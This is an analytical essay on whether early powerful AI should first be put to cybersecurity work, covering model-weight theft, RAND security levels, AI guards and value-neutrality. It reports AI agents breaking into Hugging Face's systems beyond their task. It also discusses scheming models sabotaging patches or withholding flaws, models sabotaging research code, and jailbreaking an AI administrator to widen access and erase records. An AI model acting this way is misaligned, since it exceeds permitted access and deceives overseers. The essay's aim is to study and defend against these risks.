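# Should cybersecurity be the first job given to early powerful AI? The arguments and the objections

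## The proposal and the terms it uses

Computer security is the work of preventing people from using a computer system in ways its owner did not permit. Some writers on AI strategy propose that *early powerful AI* should take up this work before any other large task. These are the first AI systems able to do long, skilled work that changes what a laboratory or a state can achieve, and they arrive while their *alignment* is still uncertain. Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers and users intend.

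Steve Newman, who co-founded the start-up that became Google Docs, writes in the Center for AI Safety's *Cybersecurity and AI* that cyberattacks and the defences against them already cost hundreds of billions of dollars a year, though he warns that reliable figures are hard to find. He thinks power grids, water works and ports run on systems that attackers could break into now, and that they have escaped disaster mostly because the states able to attack them have held back. AI may give similar skill to groups with less to lose. It may also help repair the systems, and the proposal is to make those repairs early.

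### Two versions

One version of the proposal would use AI to secure the AI laboratories themselves. Their most important asset to protect is the *model weights*, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, because anyone who copies them can run the model. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, estimates that a leading laboratory has up to billions of lines of code, and wants government agencies to develop methods for auditing and rewriting it. AI could also help with security rules. *Access to powerful AI might make computer security radically easier*, an essay on protecting weights, describes rules that an organisation made up only of people cannot keep, because they take too much labour or because the people enforcing them would also need to be watched. Cheap AI labour could make such rules practical. The essay concentrates on insiders, since most outside attackers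 begin by impersonating one.

OpenAI already does some of this. Its president, Greg Brockman, wrote in *The Defender's Window* (2026) that the company's models check code changes for vulnerabilities, sort almost all initial security alerts before a person looks at them, and search continuously for routes an attacker could take.

The other version focuses on *hardening* the software that everyone depends on, which means making it more difficult to break into before an attack. Much of this software is open-source, meaning anyone may read it and build it into a product. The two versions often appear together. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) recommends strong information security around model weights and, as a separate measure, hardening society against misuse by patching vulnerabilities.

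The two plans differ in who has to act. A laboratory can decide on and make changes to its own systems, whereas Newman estimates that millions of people are in some way responsible for the security of a digital system. Complaints about slow patching are therefore a much stronger objection to the plan to harden common software. The work overlaps, though, because laboratories run many of the same operating systems and libraries as everyone else.

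### Why the order of jobs matters

People need to choose a first job for capable AI only if it is scarce or not fully trustworthy, and developers have rationed the most capable systems. According to an article in Lawfare, Anthropic has restricted its model to a small group of organisations, while OpenAI argues for wider distribution with graduated safeguards. The article argues for "differential access", which means shaping access so that defenders gain more than attackers. It criticises both companies for lacking a concrete plan to turn access into protection for the organisations that need it most.

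The head start is also short. Brockman writes that various companies have released *open-weight models*, whose weights anyone can download, run and alter, with cyber abilities only a few months behind the frontier. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that, according to most assessments, China either has comparable models already or will have them in slightly less than a year. Defenders who start after that point will face attackers with similar tools. Newman concludes that developers should hold back a model that is unusually good at finding bugs until they have run it in private on widely used software and the fixes have reached users. Otherwise, attackers could use the same model to find and exploit those bugs before they are fixed.

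The choice is harder because developers may not be sure that an AI is aligned. A *scheming* model, one that hides its real aims from its developers, could sabotage the security measures it was supposed to run. *Access to powerful AI might make computer security radically easier* acknowledges this risk but mostly sets it aside by assuming that the models are not trying to subvert the measures. Security is not an inherently safe first job, because it gives an AI system access to sensitive code and knowledge of its vulnerabilities. Supporters of the proposal have to argue that people can check enough of the AI's work to offset these risks.

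Not all planners give the two versions equal priority. *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* advises a hypothetical AI developer called Magma. It says that until AI has made Magma's research about three times faster, the company should focus most of its preparation on raising awareness of risks, getting ready to draw safety research out of AI, and "preparing extreme security". The paper lists hardening the rest of the world separately, as one of several goals that compete for effort.

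### From discovery to installed patch

A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software, hardware or configuration that lets someone do what the owner did not permit. Some are as simple as one Newman recounts from 2017, when anyone on the internet could enter a sensitive application at the credit-report company Equifax by typing "admin" into the login and password fields. An owner can correct a flaw like that in a minute. A flaw in widely shared code takes longer to correct because the fix has to reach every product that uses the code. For example, an open-source library for reading image files might contain a mistake that lets the sender of a specially made image take over the machine that opens it, and a manufacturer might have built that library into hospital scanners.

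*Discovery* comes first. If an attacker finds the mistake before anyone else, the flaw is a *zero-day*, meaning that no fix exists, usually because the maker does not know about the flaw. The attacker can then write an *exploit*, a working method or program that uses the vulnerability. AI can search the library's code for suspicious passages, feed the library odd inputs, and build a *proof of concept*, a harmless demonstration that the flaw is real. *Introducing Patch the Planet* (Trail of Bits, 2026) describes how the security firm had dozens of engineers work on open-source projects with OpenAI's models. In the first week, they found hundreds of bugs, proposed 64 code changes and filed 51 issues across 19 projects.

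A well-meaning finder then sends a *report* to the *maintainer*, the person responsible for the open-source program, who is often an unpaid volunteer. Finders usually report in private, so that attackers do not learn of the flaw before it is fixed. AI can write the report and attach the proof of concept, but it can just as easily write a convincing report of a flaw that does not exist.

The maintainer therefore has to do *triage*, sorting reports into real and false, new and duplicate, urgent and minor. Trail of Bits describes maintainers who were already stretched before AI tools began to flood them with findings in 2026. Much of the work is discarding reports. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub, which hosts a great deal of open-source code, and its owner Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to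 99 checked reports for six projects. AI can do some of the checking. The Times Leader editorial *Fears of an AI cyber apocalypse are a bit premature* reports that a Microsoft tool took about 22 minutes and cost $3.60 on average to verify each suspected flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system.

Next the maintainer writes a *patch*, a change to the software that removes the vulnerability. AI can draft the change, run the proof of concept again to confirm that it now fails, and add a test that will catch the mistake if it comes back. Brockman recommends this routine, with people still reviewing consequential changes. He also expects AI to make more use of *formal verification*, a machine-checked mathematical proof that a program meets a written specification. Newman cautions that if the specification is wrong, the proof guarantees only that the program follows that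 specification.

The *release* is when the maintainer publishes the corrected library. This doesn't yet change anything at the hospital, because the scanner's manufacturer still has to build the new library into its product, test the result and send out a new version, and a regulator may have to approve it. AI can run the tests and search for products that contain the old library. Release also exposes the flaw, because anyone can find it by comparing the old code with the new. AI makes that comparison faster, including for attackers.

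The last step is *installation*. The *patch lag* is the time between a patch's release and its installation on the machines that need it. *Operation Patchlight* (2025), by the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, gives an average lag of 491 days for critical security updates to American hospital equipment. Newman lists some causes of such delays: staff have forgotten that a machine exists, its manufacturer has gone out of business, rules for medical devices make changes difficult, or one update forces several others. Brundage would give every administrator an AI assistant that suggests edits when a patch conflicts with the local system.

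AI can also block attempts to exploit a flaw until the patch is in place. ITPro's *OpenAI and Cisco partner to fight AI bug avalanche* describes Shirudo, an open-source project in which AI agents write small programs that do this from inside the Linux kernel. The agents test each program before applying it. OpenAI and Cisco say that Shirudo blocked exploits of two recent vulnerabilities, which is encouraging, but the test was their own.

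AI can help less as a flaw moves from discovery to an installed patch. Discovery, triage and patching consist largely of reading, writing and running code. Installing the patch also depends on budgets, regulators and whether a hospital, for example, can spare its scanner for an afternoon.

### The reasons and the objections

Advocates give three reasons for putting security first. The first is that thieves who copied a laboratory's model weights would undo most other plans for managing AI. In 80,000 Hours' *15 expert takes on infosec in the age of AI* (2025), Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI strategy, argues this by imagining futures that go well. The second is that security work is *value-neutral*, meaning it needs little agreement about what is good. The third is that people can partly check its results, for instance by running a proof-of-concept exploit against the patched program.

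Critics answer that owners install patches slowly, so a fix may exist for months without protecting anybody. They point out that attackers gain from the same AI, so its effect on the *offence-defence balance* (the resources needed to attack successfully compared with those needed to prevent it) is in doubt. An attacker also needs only one hole, so a defender must close them all.

### Where the idea came from

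The claim that security should come early is older than today's AI systems. Christine Peterson, Mark S. Miller and Allison Duettmann made it in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, a paper for a 2017 colloquium on catastrophic risk at the University of California, Los Angeles. They use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean AI that exceeds human intelligence in all intellectual tasks.

The paper argues that cyber risk comes before AGI risk and is also part of it, since a world safe against AGI would already be safe against cyberattack. According to the paper, even if the first AGI were kept in an impenetrable box, knowledge of how to build one would spread, and other people would build and release their own. Only rules enforced by other computer systems would then restrain these AGIs, and that enforcement would be only as secure as the computers running it. The paper therefore calls trustworthy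 cybersecurity "a prerequisite" for its other proposals. It ranks better security for the American power grid's software as by far its most urgent recommendation.

Peterson and colleagues wanted to rebuild computing on designs that give each program only the permissions it needs, with formal proofs where possible, rather than patch software faster. Their model was seL4, a small operating-system core with such a proof. A sound proof holds however intelligent the attacker is, so people could in principle finish the work before AGI arrives. The seL4 proof does assume, however, that the hardware behaves as its formal model describes. Peterson and colleagues were more worried about adoption. Most of the necessary techniques had been known since the 1960s and 1970s, but a multi-trillion-dollar stock of software already stood on insecure foundations. They also thought that any security mechanism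 that cost even 3 per cent more was very unlikely to be widely adopted.

The paper puts security before AGI, but it leaves the work mostly to people and doesn't assign it to early AI. Using AI for the work might lower the cost of rebuilding, but owners would still have to agree to switch.

Brundage's *Operation Patchlight*, part of an Institute for Progress collection called The Launch Sequence, does propose giving the work to AI, and its argument is economic. Brundage cites an assessment that 70 per cent of commercially used code derives from open-source libraries, yet few people have a strong reason to pay for the security of those libraries. An attacker can make millions from a single ransomware attack, but the benefit of repairing a library is spread thinly over many users, each of whom counts on others to find the bugs. Economists call this a market failure, because people following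 their own incentives produce too little of something valuable. Brundage sees a related failure at hospitals and power plants, where the defenders are often lone administrators or small teams, too poor and too scattered to attract the start-ups that sell security tools.

His plan has a part for each problem. "Fix" would pay non-profit organisations to find and repair flaws in open-source code with the newest models, at $100 million for the rest of 2025, $300 million for 2026 and $1 billion for 2027. "Empower" would add $1 billion in grants for tools that help infrastructure defenders, bringing the total to $2.4 billion over three years. AI developers would also provide at least $1 billion a year in free or cheaper AI for five years. For comparison, he puts the past funding of Alpha-Omega, a security programme at the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), in the low millions. In October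 2026, OpenSSF published a guide to finding and fixing vulnerabilities with AI.

The market-failure argument explains well why the work hasn't been done. It gives less reason to think that AI is what's missing, since funding maintainers would help even without AI. Brundage's own budget includes money for people to choose which code to examine, inspect patches by hand and contact maintainers.

### Kinds of evidence

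Part of the dispute is theoretical. A model of attackers and defenders can show what follows if both sides have the same AI, but only as far as its assumptions hold. Controlled tests measure ability more directly. Researchers ask an AI system to find software flaws they already know about, or to write a patch that they then try to break. They can repeat the trial and change one condition at a time. But they also choose the targets, and a test network lacks the people involved in running a real one, such as hospital administrators.

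Field records count real reports, patches and installations, so they capture delays that laboratory tests leave out. Many of these records are kept by parties with an interest in the results. Trail of Bits did its work in partnership with OpenAI, and Brockman's company sells the kind of tools he urges defenders to adopt. A count of flaws found also does not show how many remain. When Brockman had a model examine his personal website, it listed 13 issues in about 15 minutes, but he thought many of them probably could not be exploited on their own.

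Case reports describe single events, such as the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One good report can establish that AI agents are able to do something outside the laboratory, but not how often they do it, and attacks that nobody notices or discloses go unrecorded. Surveys and official assessments draw on experience and sometimes on secret information, so they are useful where public data is thin. They are still judgements, and they can leave a lot uncertain. For example, the assessments that CSIS summarises leave it unclear whether China's best cyber models already match America's or are most of a year behind.

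## Why secured model weights are said to come before other plans

Calling secured weights a precondition means claiming that other plans for managing powerful AI will fail without them, even if those plans are carried out well. *Dan Braun's Shortform* addresses this argument to safety researchers who want the models secured but think security hardly affects their own work. Braun's example is *AI control*, the design of safeguards that hold even if a model tries to subvert its developers. He reasons that any model that needs such safeguards will be capable enough for leading states to spend heavily on stealing it. If a state succeeded, control measures inside the laboratory would not stop the stolen copy from causing harm.

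With the consequences that other writers add, the argument runs as follows:

1. A laboratory trains a model that could do great harm if people misused it or lost control of it.
2. A capable attacker tries to steal the weights, and the laboratory's defences are too weak to prevent it.
3. The thief can run the model without the laboratory's safeguards.
4. The laboratory loses the lead that it meant to spend on making its systems safe.
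5. If the laboratory pauses, work on the model continues anyway, because the thief can carry on from the same point.
6. An intruder who can alter the weights, or the systems that run them, can spoil later work that the laboratory does with the model.
7. The laboratory therefore has to secure the weights before it can rely on its other plans.

A laboratory applies many of its safeguards from outside the model. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes how Anthropic banned accounts that had misused its model Claude, which it could do partly because it oversees the system Claude runs on. It would not have that oversight of a stolen copy running on the thief's machines. Training builds other safeguards into the weights, but anyone who has the weights can remove those safeguards.

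Running a stolen model is also cheap compared with training one. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It put the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). RAND also counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which a model among the most capable of its time leaked permanently.

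Whoever steals a model may be less careful with it than its developer. *Securing AI from exfiltration* describes one outcome to prevent, in which a state or company steals a model that can improve itself, runs it without adequate controls and loses control of what it becomes.

Tampering is a separate danger from theft because it requires changing the weights, not just reading them. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried* (2026) describes how a model could sabotage the code that researchers use for experiments, fudge numbers or hide inconvenient results. The article is mainly about a model that does this unprompted, but an intruder could try to alter a model so that it does the same. According to Transformer, Claude writes over 80 per cent of Anthropic's internal code, so an altered model could affect much of a laboratory's work. RAND's study covers protection against theft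 but not against tampering.

### A careful laboratory called Magma

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky worked through the timing in *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* and a follow-up essay on deployment, using a fictional laboratory called Magma. *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* later reused the name. Magma has good reason to think that within a year it can build AI powerful enough to transform the world. It then has between six months and two years before anyone else is likely to deploy something comparable. Magma may release a system that pursues the wrong goals if it hurries, but a less careful developer may do so if Magma waits too long.

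In the first phase of Karnofsky's scenario, Magma doesn't yet have a system that is both very powerful and reliably aligned. Its central goal is to get one, but it also works on internal security, on agreements with competitors to ease the race, and on evidence and techniques that other developers can use. The security work is meant to keep thieves from taking the weights and to keep Magma's own unproven AI from exploiting flaws to escape.

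Magma waits until the second phase, when it has good grounds to trust some of its systems, before offering those systems to the rest of the world to find and patch vulnerabilities. In the third phase, the danger of misaligned AI is very low everywhere, and the main worry is what people will do with AI that obeys them.

In Karnofsky's scenario, Magma has only six months to two years to test and correct its systems, and a careless thief could take away most of that time overnight. But Karnofsky has Magma work on security and alignment at the same time, and secure itself well before it uses AI to repair other people's software. The scenario therefore supports securing laboratories early, and gives much less support to using AI of uncertain alignment on shared software.

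A thief who steals Magma's model doesn't also get Magma's staff, chips or next model, and might soon fall behind again. The exception is a model that can do AI research by itself. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) warns that such stolen models could go on to improve themselves or other systems. The thief would still need enough chips, but would no longer need Magma's researchers.

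### What it takes to keep a state out

RAND interviewed about thirty specialists from governments, security firms and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to gain access to model weights. They range from guessing passwords to bribing staff and armed break-ins, and attackers have used the vast majority of them against real organisations. RAND then defined five security levels, each based on the kind of attacker it should be able to stop.

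| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | None specified |
| 2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted attempts | None specified |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Two |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state groups | Four |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Eight |

In announcing the study, RAND (2024) estimated that an amateur would have a less than 20 per cent chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in a model's machine-learning software, while the most capable state would have a more than 80 per cent chance. These estimates assume that the target is a technology company with only basic defences. An attacker who succeeds gets closer to the weights but may still be some way from stealing them.

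The weights have one natural protection, their size. The largest models take up terabytes, so a laboratory can put the weights behind hardware that limits how fast data can leave. At one megabyte per second, a one-terabyte file would take more than eleven days to get out, which gives security staff time to notice. RAND's specialists argued heatedly about this measure. Some thought it extremely useful and nearly free of side effects, while others thought it would fail and badly hamper legitimate work. They agreed more readily on *confidential computing*, which keeps data encrypted even while a processor is using it, though the technique wasn't ready for everyday use in 2024.

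Level 5 is much stricter. A laboratory would keep the weights on a completely isolated network except when serving users, and RAND thought that serving users at this level still needed research. It judged level 5 impossible at the time and expected laboratories to need help from national security agencies. The specialists also disagreed widely about what would stop a state. Some believed the level 3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others believed no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

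Laboratories have since tightened their rules. In 2025, The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* reported that OpenAI kept internal systems offline unless someone had explicitly approved a connection. But *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* estimates that reaching level 5, the top of the scale, could take five years of research and development. In December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at level 3 or slightly below. The report relied on two unnamed people, and Reuters could not confirm it, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*.

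Anthropic's own admission is better evidence. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) reports that the company acknowledged in August that its measures were not enough to stop sophisticated insiders and advanced state hackers, and added that no leading developer had reached the necessary level. The argument's assumption that defences are weak is therefore sound for now, at least where the attacker is a determined state.

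### AI labour as the guard

In *Access to powerful AI might make computer security radically easier*, Buck Shlegeris objects that such gloomy forecasts leave out the help AI could give defenders. By the time a laboratory has a model that governments badly want to steal, it can also use that model to work on its defences.

Shlegeris's clearest example is permissions. SELinux, a set of tools for Linux, can limit people and programs to just what a task requires, but hardly anyone outside the military uses it because it is so annoying to configure. Someone has to write perhaps a hundred lines of permissions for a single script, run it, see what fails and work out which permission is missing. He expects AI to do this very quickly.

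AI could also help investigate security alerts. Security software already detects odd events, such as an unexpected network connection, but a person then has to read the relevant code to find out why they happened. Cheap AI labour would let a laboratory investigate far more of them. Shlegeris would also have an AI read every command that staff type, along with its context, then block the very suspicious ones and mark the doubtful ones for review. For some tasks, staff could not type commands at all. They would describe what they want in English to an AI administrator, on the theory that a spy would find it harder to hide a trick in a plain description.

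A spy might still *jailbreak* the AI, meaning write a message that gets it to ignore its rules. Shlegeris answers that a spy can't practise safely inside the laboratory, because the company could catch and fire them after the first attempt, even if the hundredth would have worked. The AI also doesn't always need to read anything the suspect wrote. But he says he is very unsure whether these methods would greatly reduce the risk overall.

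A comment under the essay replies that the guarding AI would become the main target. Intelligence agencies target system administrators' accounts because those accounts give access to everything else, and an AI administrator would be even more valuable to them. An insider who knew the right message could have it widen his access, delete the records and invent evidence against a colleague who noticed. The commenter adds that AI-designed security is difficult to test. A laboratory can try a new model to see whether it is more capable, but a security system has to withstand every attack, including ones that exploit a blind spot shared by all the AIs that designed it.

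Other commenters made more practical complaints. Some thought the models of 2024 would constantly break things even without an attacker. That complaint is weaker now that OpenAI's models sort almost all of the company's initial security alerts. A complaint that holds up better is that permissions work well only when people find ways to do their jobs with less access, and staff at a company in a hurry may threaten to leave for a competitor if security slows them down.

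The reply that the guard itself becomes a target applies more strongly to some of Shlegeris's methods than to others. When an AI drafts a list of permissions, people can read it and ordinary software can enforce it, so nobody can later gain access by persuading the AI. An AI that investigates alerts can miss an attack or wrongly clear a suspect, but it doesn't need the power to change anything. An AI administrator is more dangerous because it holds the access that the laboratory took away from its staff. A cautious laboratory could adopt the first two methods and put off the administrator until it had better evidence.

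### Getting the model without stealing the file

Even if the weights were perfectly protected, there would be other ways to acquire a model's abilities. In *distillation*, a developer sends a stronger model a very large number of questions and trains a new model on the answers. The Decoder reports that American companies have accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of building models this way from OpenAI's, and that DeepSeek had not commented. The new model's developer chooses its safeguards, so here too the original laboratory loses control over how people use the result.

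RAND includes distillation among its 38 attack methods, and suggests limiting the number of queries per account and watching for suspicious patterns. A customer with many accounts could get around the limit. The specialists agreed that nobody really knew how well such attacks would work. Distillation requires access to the model's answers, so outsiders can't use it on a model that the laboratory keeps to itself. The precondition therefore has to cover access as well as the weights, but a company that sells access to its model can only partly restrict it.

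Research ideas are harder to contain than weights. An engineer can memorize a model's design, and many more employees need to know the design than need to copy the weights. OpenAI now lets staff discuss some projects only with colleagues who have clearance. Someone who learns the ideas must still find the data and chips and pay for the training, so a leak shortens a laboratory's lead but doesn't end it immediately. Braun accounts for leaked ideas in his version of the argument by counting the theft of enough insights to rebuild a model as well as the theft of the model itself.

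Published models also weaken the argument. Once anyone can download a model's weights, as RAND points out, there is no value in securing a particular copy. The Chinese company Moonshot's own assessment, reported by CBS News, is that its open-weight model Kimi K3 is behind the best American models overall but ahead of some of them on certain tasks. If open-weight models are only a few months behind, as Brockman says, then keeping any one set of weights secret protects a lead of only a few months.

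Suppose a thief needs one month to get a stolen model running. If the nearest rival would have taken twelve months to match that model, the laboratory loses eleven months of its lead. If someone is going to publish an equally good model in four months, the laboratory loses three. By then it will have trained a better model, which it also has to protect. RAND notes that advanced intruders usually go undiscovered for years, so a single break-in could yield several generations of models.

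### Whether an unsecured AI can do the securing

Using AI to protect model weights looks circular, because a model good enough to help is already worth stealing and the laboratory hasn't secured it yet. Even so, OpenAI told the Financial Times that AI tools are among its layers of protection, according to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026).

Much of the work can start without AI. RAND's first recommendations in 2024 were to keep fewer copies of the weights, give fewer people access to them, harden the software staff use to run the model, and set up insider-threat programmes. RAND thought laboratories could do all of this within a year, though few had. Each such improvement shortens the time during which a useful AI is in use but poorly protected.

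A laboratory can also have an older model guard a newer one. The older model is less attractive to thieves, and the laboratory has had longer to study it. Shlegeris similarly proposes that models the laboratory trusts should watch the ones it doesn't. One commenter doubts that a suitable guard exists, because an AI may be either too weak for the job or too capable to trust. AI already does some security work, which counts against the strong form of this objection, but an older model still might not notice what a much more capable one was doing.

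The guard could instead be an open-weight model, whose weights are already public. Hugging Face used such models to investigate its break-in after the safeguards on closed models misclassified the work as an attack. But a spy can download the same model and practise attacking it in private, and Shlegeris was relying on spies having very few attempts.

The circularity matters more for tampering than for theft. If someone steals a copy of the guard, the original keeps working, although the thief can study the copy for weaknesses. An altered guard may leave the laboratory worse off than having no guard at all, because the laboratory will believe the guard's reports. The laboratory therefore needs to protect the guard's weights from changes before giving it authority. It can begin by recording a digital fingerprint of the approved file and checking that every running copy matches. This detects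 later changes, but not a fault already present when the laboratory approved the file.

### How long each step holds

The claim that a thief escapes the safeguards is correct for any model that is clearly better than those available for download. It stops mattering for that model once an equally capable one can be downloaded, which on current estimates takes a few months. The laboratory then has the same problem with its next model, which is a reason to build lasting defences even though level 5 may take years to reach and each model's lead lasts only months.

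How much a laboratory loses when its model is stolen depends on how far ahead it was. Magma could lose a lead of as much as two years. A laboratory only slightly ahead of published models has much less to lose, unless its newest model can do AI research with little human help and the thief has the chips to run it. In that case, a lead of even a few months could be very valuable, and theft would do the most harm just when the laboratory most needed the time.

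Securing the weights can protect a pause only until the nearest developer who hasn't paused catches up, and then the pause fails even without a theft. A longer pause needs agreements with other developers, which Magma seeks from the start in Karnofsky's scenario, and securing the weights gives it more time to reach them. Theft also doesn't ruin every other plan. Evidence about which safety methods work remains useful after a model leaks, and a thief who wants to stay in control of the stolen model has some reason to use those methods.

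Unlike the danger from theft, the danger from tampering has no time limit, because publishing a rival model doesn't repair the altered one. The damage grows as the laboratory hands more of its coding and research to AI. Protection against tampering is close to a precondition for other plans, since a laboratory can't rely on work from a model that someone may have changed. The laboratory has to build this protection in addition to the defences against theft that RAND's levels measure.

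## Whether security work is neutral between values

Laboratories may have to secure their model weights before their other plans can work, but that doesn't settle whether they should give the job to an AI of uncertain alignment. Supporters argue partly that security work is value-neutral, which can mean three things. The *specification claim* is that people can state the task and recognise success without a theory of what is good. The *agreement claim* is that people with opposed values all want the work done. The *power claim* is that doing the work doesn't shift power from some people to others.

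### A memory error and a treaty

According to Federal News Network's *The AI arms race everyone's ignoring* (2026), Anthropic's model Mythos found a 16-year-old memory error in FFmpeg, an open-source library that other programs use to play video and sound.

Suppose a video file lists its size as 1,000 bytes but actually holds 1,200. The program that opens it sets aside room for 1,000. If it copies all 1,200 without checking, the last 200 overwrite neighbouring memory, which may record the instruction the program should run next. Someone who builds the file carefully can choose that instruction and take over the machine. To repair this simple memory error, a programmer adds a line or two that compares the sizes before copying.

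A maintainer can specify this repair in one sentence: the library must never write outside the memory it set aside, and every valid video must play as before. Writing that sentence doesn't require an opinion about which videos are worth watching, so the specification claim is true here.

The claim that people with different values agree on security work is partly true. A hospital, a bank and a police force all open videos, and each wants its own copy of the software library repaired. But a police force that uses the error to get into suspects' phones doesn't want everyone else's copy repaired. It can't keep the repair to itself, because an open-source fix is public.

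The power claim is false if anyone was using the error. Fixing it takes a way into phones from the police and from any criminal gang that knew of it, and the phones' owners gain. If nobody had found the error yet, fixing it takes away no power that anyone already had, but it prevents anyone from using the error later.

All three claims fail when a government asks an AI whether to sign a treaty that limits the training of powerful AI. The AI would have to weigh the risk of cheating against the cost of inspections, and benefits lost now against dangers avoided later. People who agree on every fact may still weigh these differently, so no test can show that the advice was right. Good advice would also give the government an advantage over the other parties, who may not want it to get what it wants.

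The contrast between these two tasks doesn't hold for everything in the two fields. Checking that the English and Chinese texts of a treaty list the same limits is about as easy to specify as the repair. Deciding whether to disconnect a hospital's network during an attack is security work, but it requires weighing patients' safety against the theft of records.

### Why a narrow task doesn't make a safe worker

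If the specification claim is true of a task, the AI needs less judgement to do it. For the treaty, developers would want an AI with sound views on questions they themselves disagree about, and they would have to choose whose views to train into it. They can avoid both problems with the memory error, because an AI with strange ideas about justice would have no reason to apply them when comparing two numbers. An AI that is only partly aligned could therefore do useful work on the library, and people with very different morals could accept the result.

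But this only reduces what the AI has to know about values, and doesn't show that the AI has no harmful aims. A compiler, which turns written code into something a computer can run, has no knowledge of values and no aims, but a scheming model may know exactly what its developers value and use that knowledge to deceive them. Such a model could add the size check correctly and slip a subtler error into the same patch, or report nineteen of the twenty flaws it finds and keep the last one for itself. The specification covers only the finished library, so the AI can meet it and still do a good deal of harm with its access.

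People already use a version of this trick. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) warns that attackers could hide new vulnerabilities in the fixes they offer to overworked maintainers. It also notes that philosophers have traditionally treated tools as value-neutral and held the user responsible. That view is hard to apply to an AI agent that picks its own targets.

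An AI that doesn't want to do harm still needs limits on its methods. OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face to get the answer to a security exercise they were supposed to solve. Developers therefore have to specify both the result they want and which systems the AI may access. These limits are much easier to write down than a theory of the good, but the AI has to follow them even when breaking them would help it finish the task.

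### Rogaway on security and power

The computer scientist Phillip Rogaway is a well-known critic of the claim that technical work does not change who holds power. He addressed *The Moral Character of Cryptographic Work* (2015) to his fellow cryptographers, two years after Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA). He thought most of them saw their field as a politically neutral set of puzzles. He argued that cryptography "rearranges power" because it determines who can do what, and with what information. He used the term *implicit politics* for the way scientists can change power relations as a by-product of their work, without intending to.

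Some of his examples favor ordinary people, and others favor institutions. Conventional encryption tends to help ordinary people because it is cheap, easy to share, and strong enough to keep a person's messages from a state. A film company can use the same mathematics against its customers by sending them an encrypted film and locking the key inside a device they can't open. *Identity-based encryption* lets people write to someone securely using just that person's email address, but it requires a central authority that issues everyone's secret keys and so could read everyone's messages.

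*Differential privacy* adds noise to the answers to database queries, so that the answers barely depend on whether any one person's data is included. Rogaway objects that the definition treats the people who ask questions as the adversary and the database's owner as trustworthy, although past breaches suggest that the owner is the greater threat. Ilya Mironov, an expert on the method, told him that these roles are abstract. A company could treat its own analysts as the adversary, and in one version people keep their data to themselves. Rogaway replied that there would nearly always be a central database anyway, because the owners want to hold the data.

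Their exchange also complicates the specification claim. Differential privacy has an exact mathematical definition that includes no account of what is good. But anyone who applies it has to decide whom to distrust, so an AI could meet the definition and still protect the wrong party.

Rogaway was mostly discussing the design of new systems, whereas someone who repairs a memory error doesn't create a new authority. His remarks on *cryptanalysis*, the search for weaknesses in codes, are closer to this case. Academics publish the weaknesses they find so that designers can fix them, while intelligence agencies look for weaknesses to use. He concludes that similar work tends to have opposite effects depending on who does it. Similarly, if an AI finds flaws in FFmpeg, its findings protect people if they go to the maintainers but expose them if they go to an attacker.

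I think this defeats the power claim.

 It doesn't count against doing the work, though. Rogaway himself wants cryptographers to shift power, towards the people whom governments watch.

### Whose systems come first

When developers limit access to their most capable models, they choose whom to help first. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) reported in April that Anthropic had given Mythos only to the 40 members of Project Glasswing.

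Microsoft, one of the companies with access to Mythos, had to choose which bugs to fix first. ProPublica's *Anthropic's New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever* describes a recording of a company meeting in May. In April alone, Mythos had found 90 "critical" and 141 "important" bugs in SharePoint, Microsoft's collaboration software. Engineers had about two weeks left before the company expected the rest of the world to catch up. Microsoft concentrated on those two classes and planned to fix "moderate" bugs eventually. ProPublica found no mention of "low" ones in the documents it reviewed.

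The specification of a repair doesn't determine these choices, and few people get to make them. Happe and colleagues worry that Europe and poorer countries have little say because American and Chinese companies supply most of the capable models. They add that the American government opposed Anthropic's plan to give more companies access to Mythos. Open-weight models would prevent such gatekeeping, but attackers could use them too.

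The best reply is that people with different values could accept a simple rule, such as repairing first whatever would hurt the most people if attackers used it. The choice also matters less when code is shared. If a Glasswing member gets FFmpeg repaired, a clinic in Lagos can use the same fix as a bank in New York. The choice still matters for SharePoint, which only Microsoft can repair and only SharePoint's users need. Even with the rule, someone has to decide whether, for example, a day without electricity is worse than the theft of a million medical records.

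Companies and governments can at least give the decision to people with a better claim to make it. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, reports on a five-stage plan from OpenAI that lets maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first. Maintainers know their software, but they still have to choose between warning a few large users early and telling everyone at once. The American government has set up a clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, which Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* describes as a voluntary scheme for checking AI-found flaws and prioritizing repairs. The Treasury, the Department of War and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency run it. American voters have some control over those agencies, but foreign users of the same software have none.

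### Flaws that governments keep

Governments sometimes have reasons to leave a software flaw unfixed. Jason Healey and Michael Daniel write in *After the Flood* (2026) that the United States was one of the earliest and most prolific users of zero-days, but that even the NSA's hackers thought some flaws were so dangerous that they wanted to tell the software's makers.

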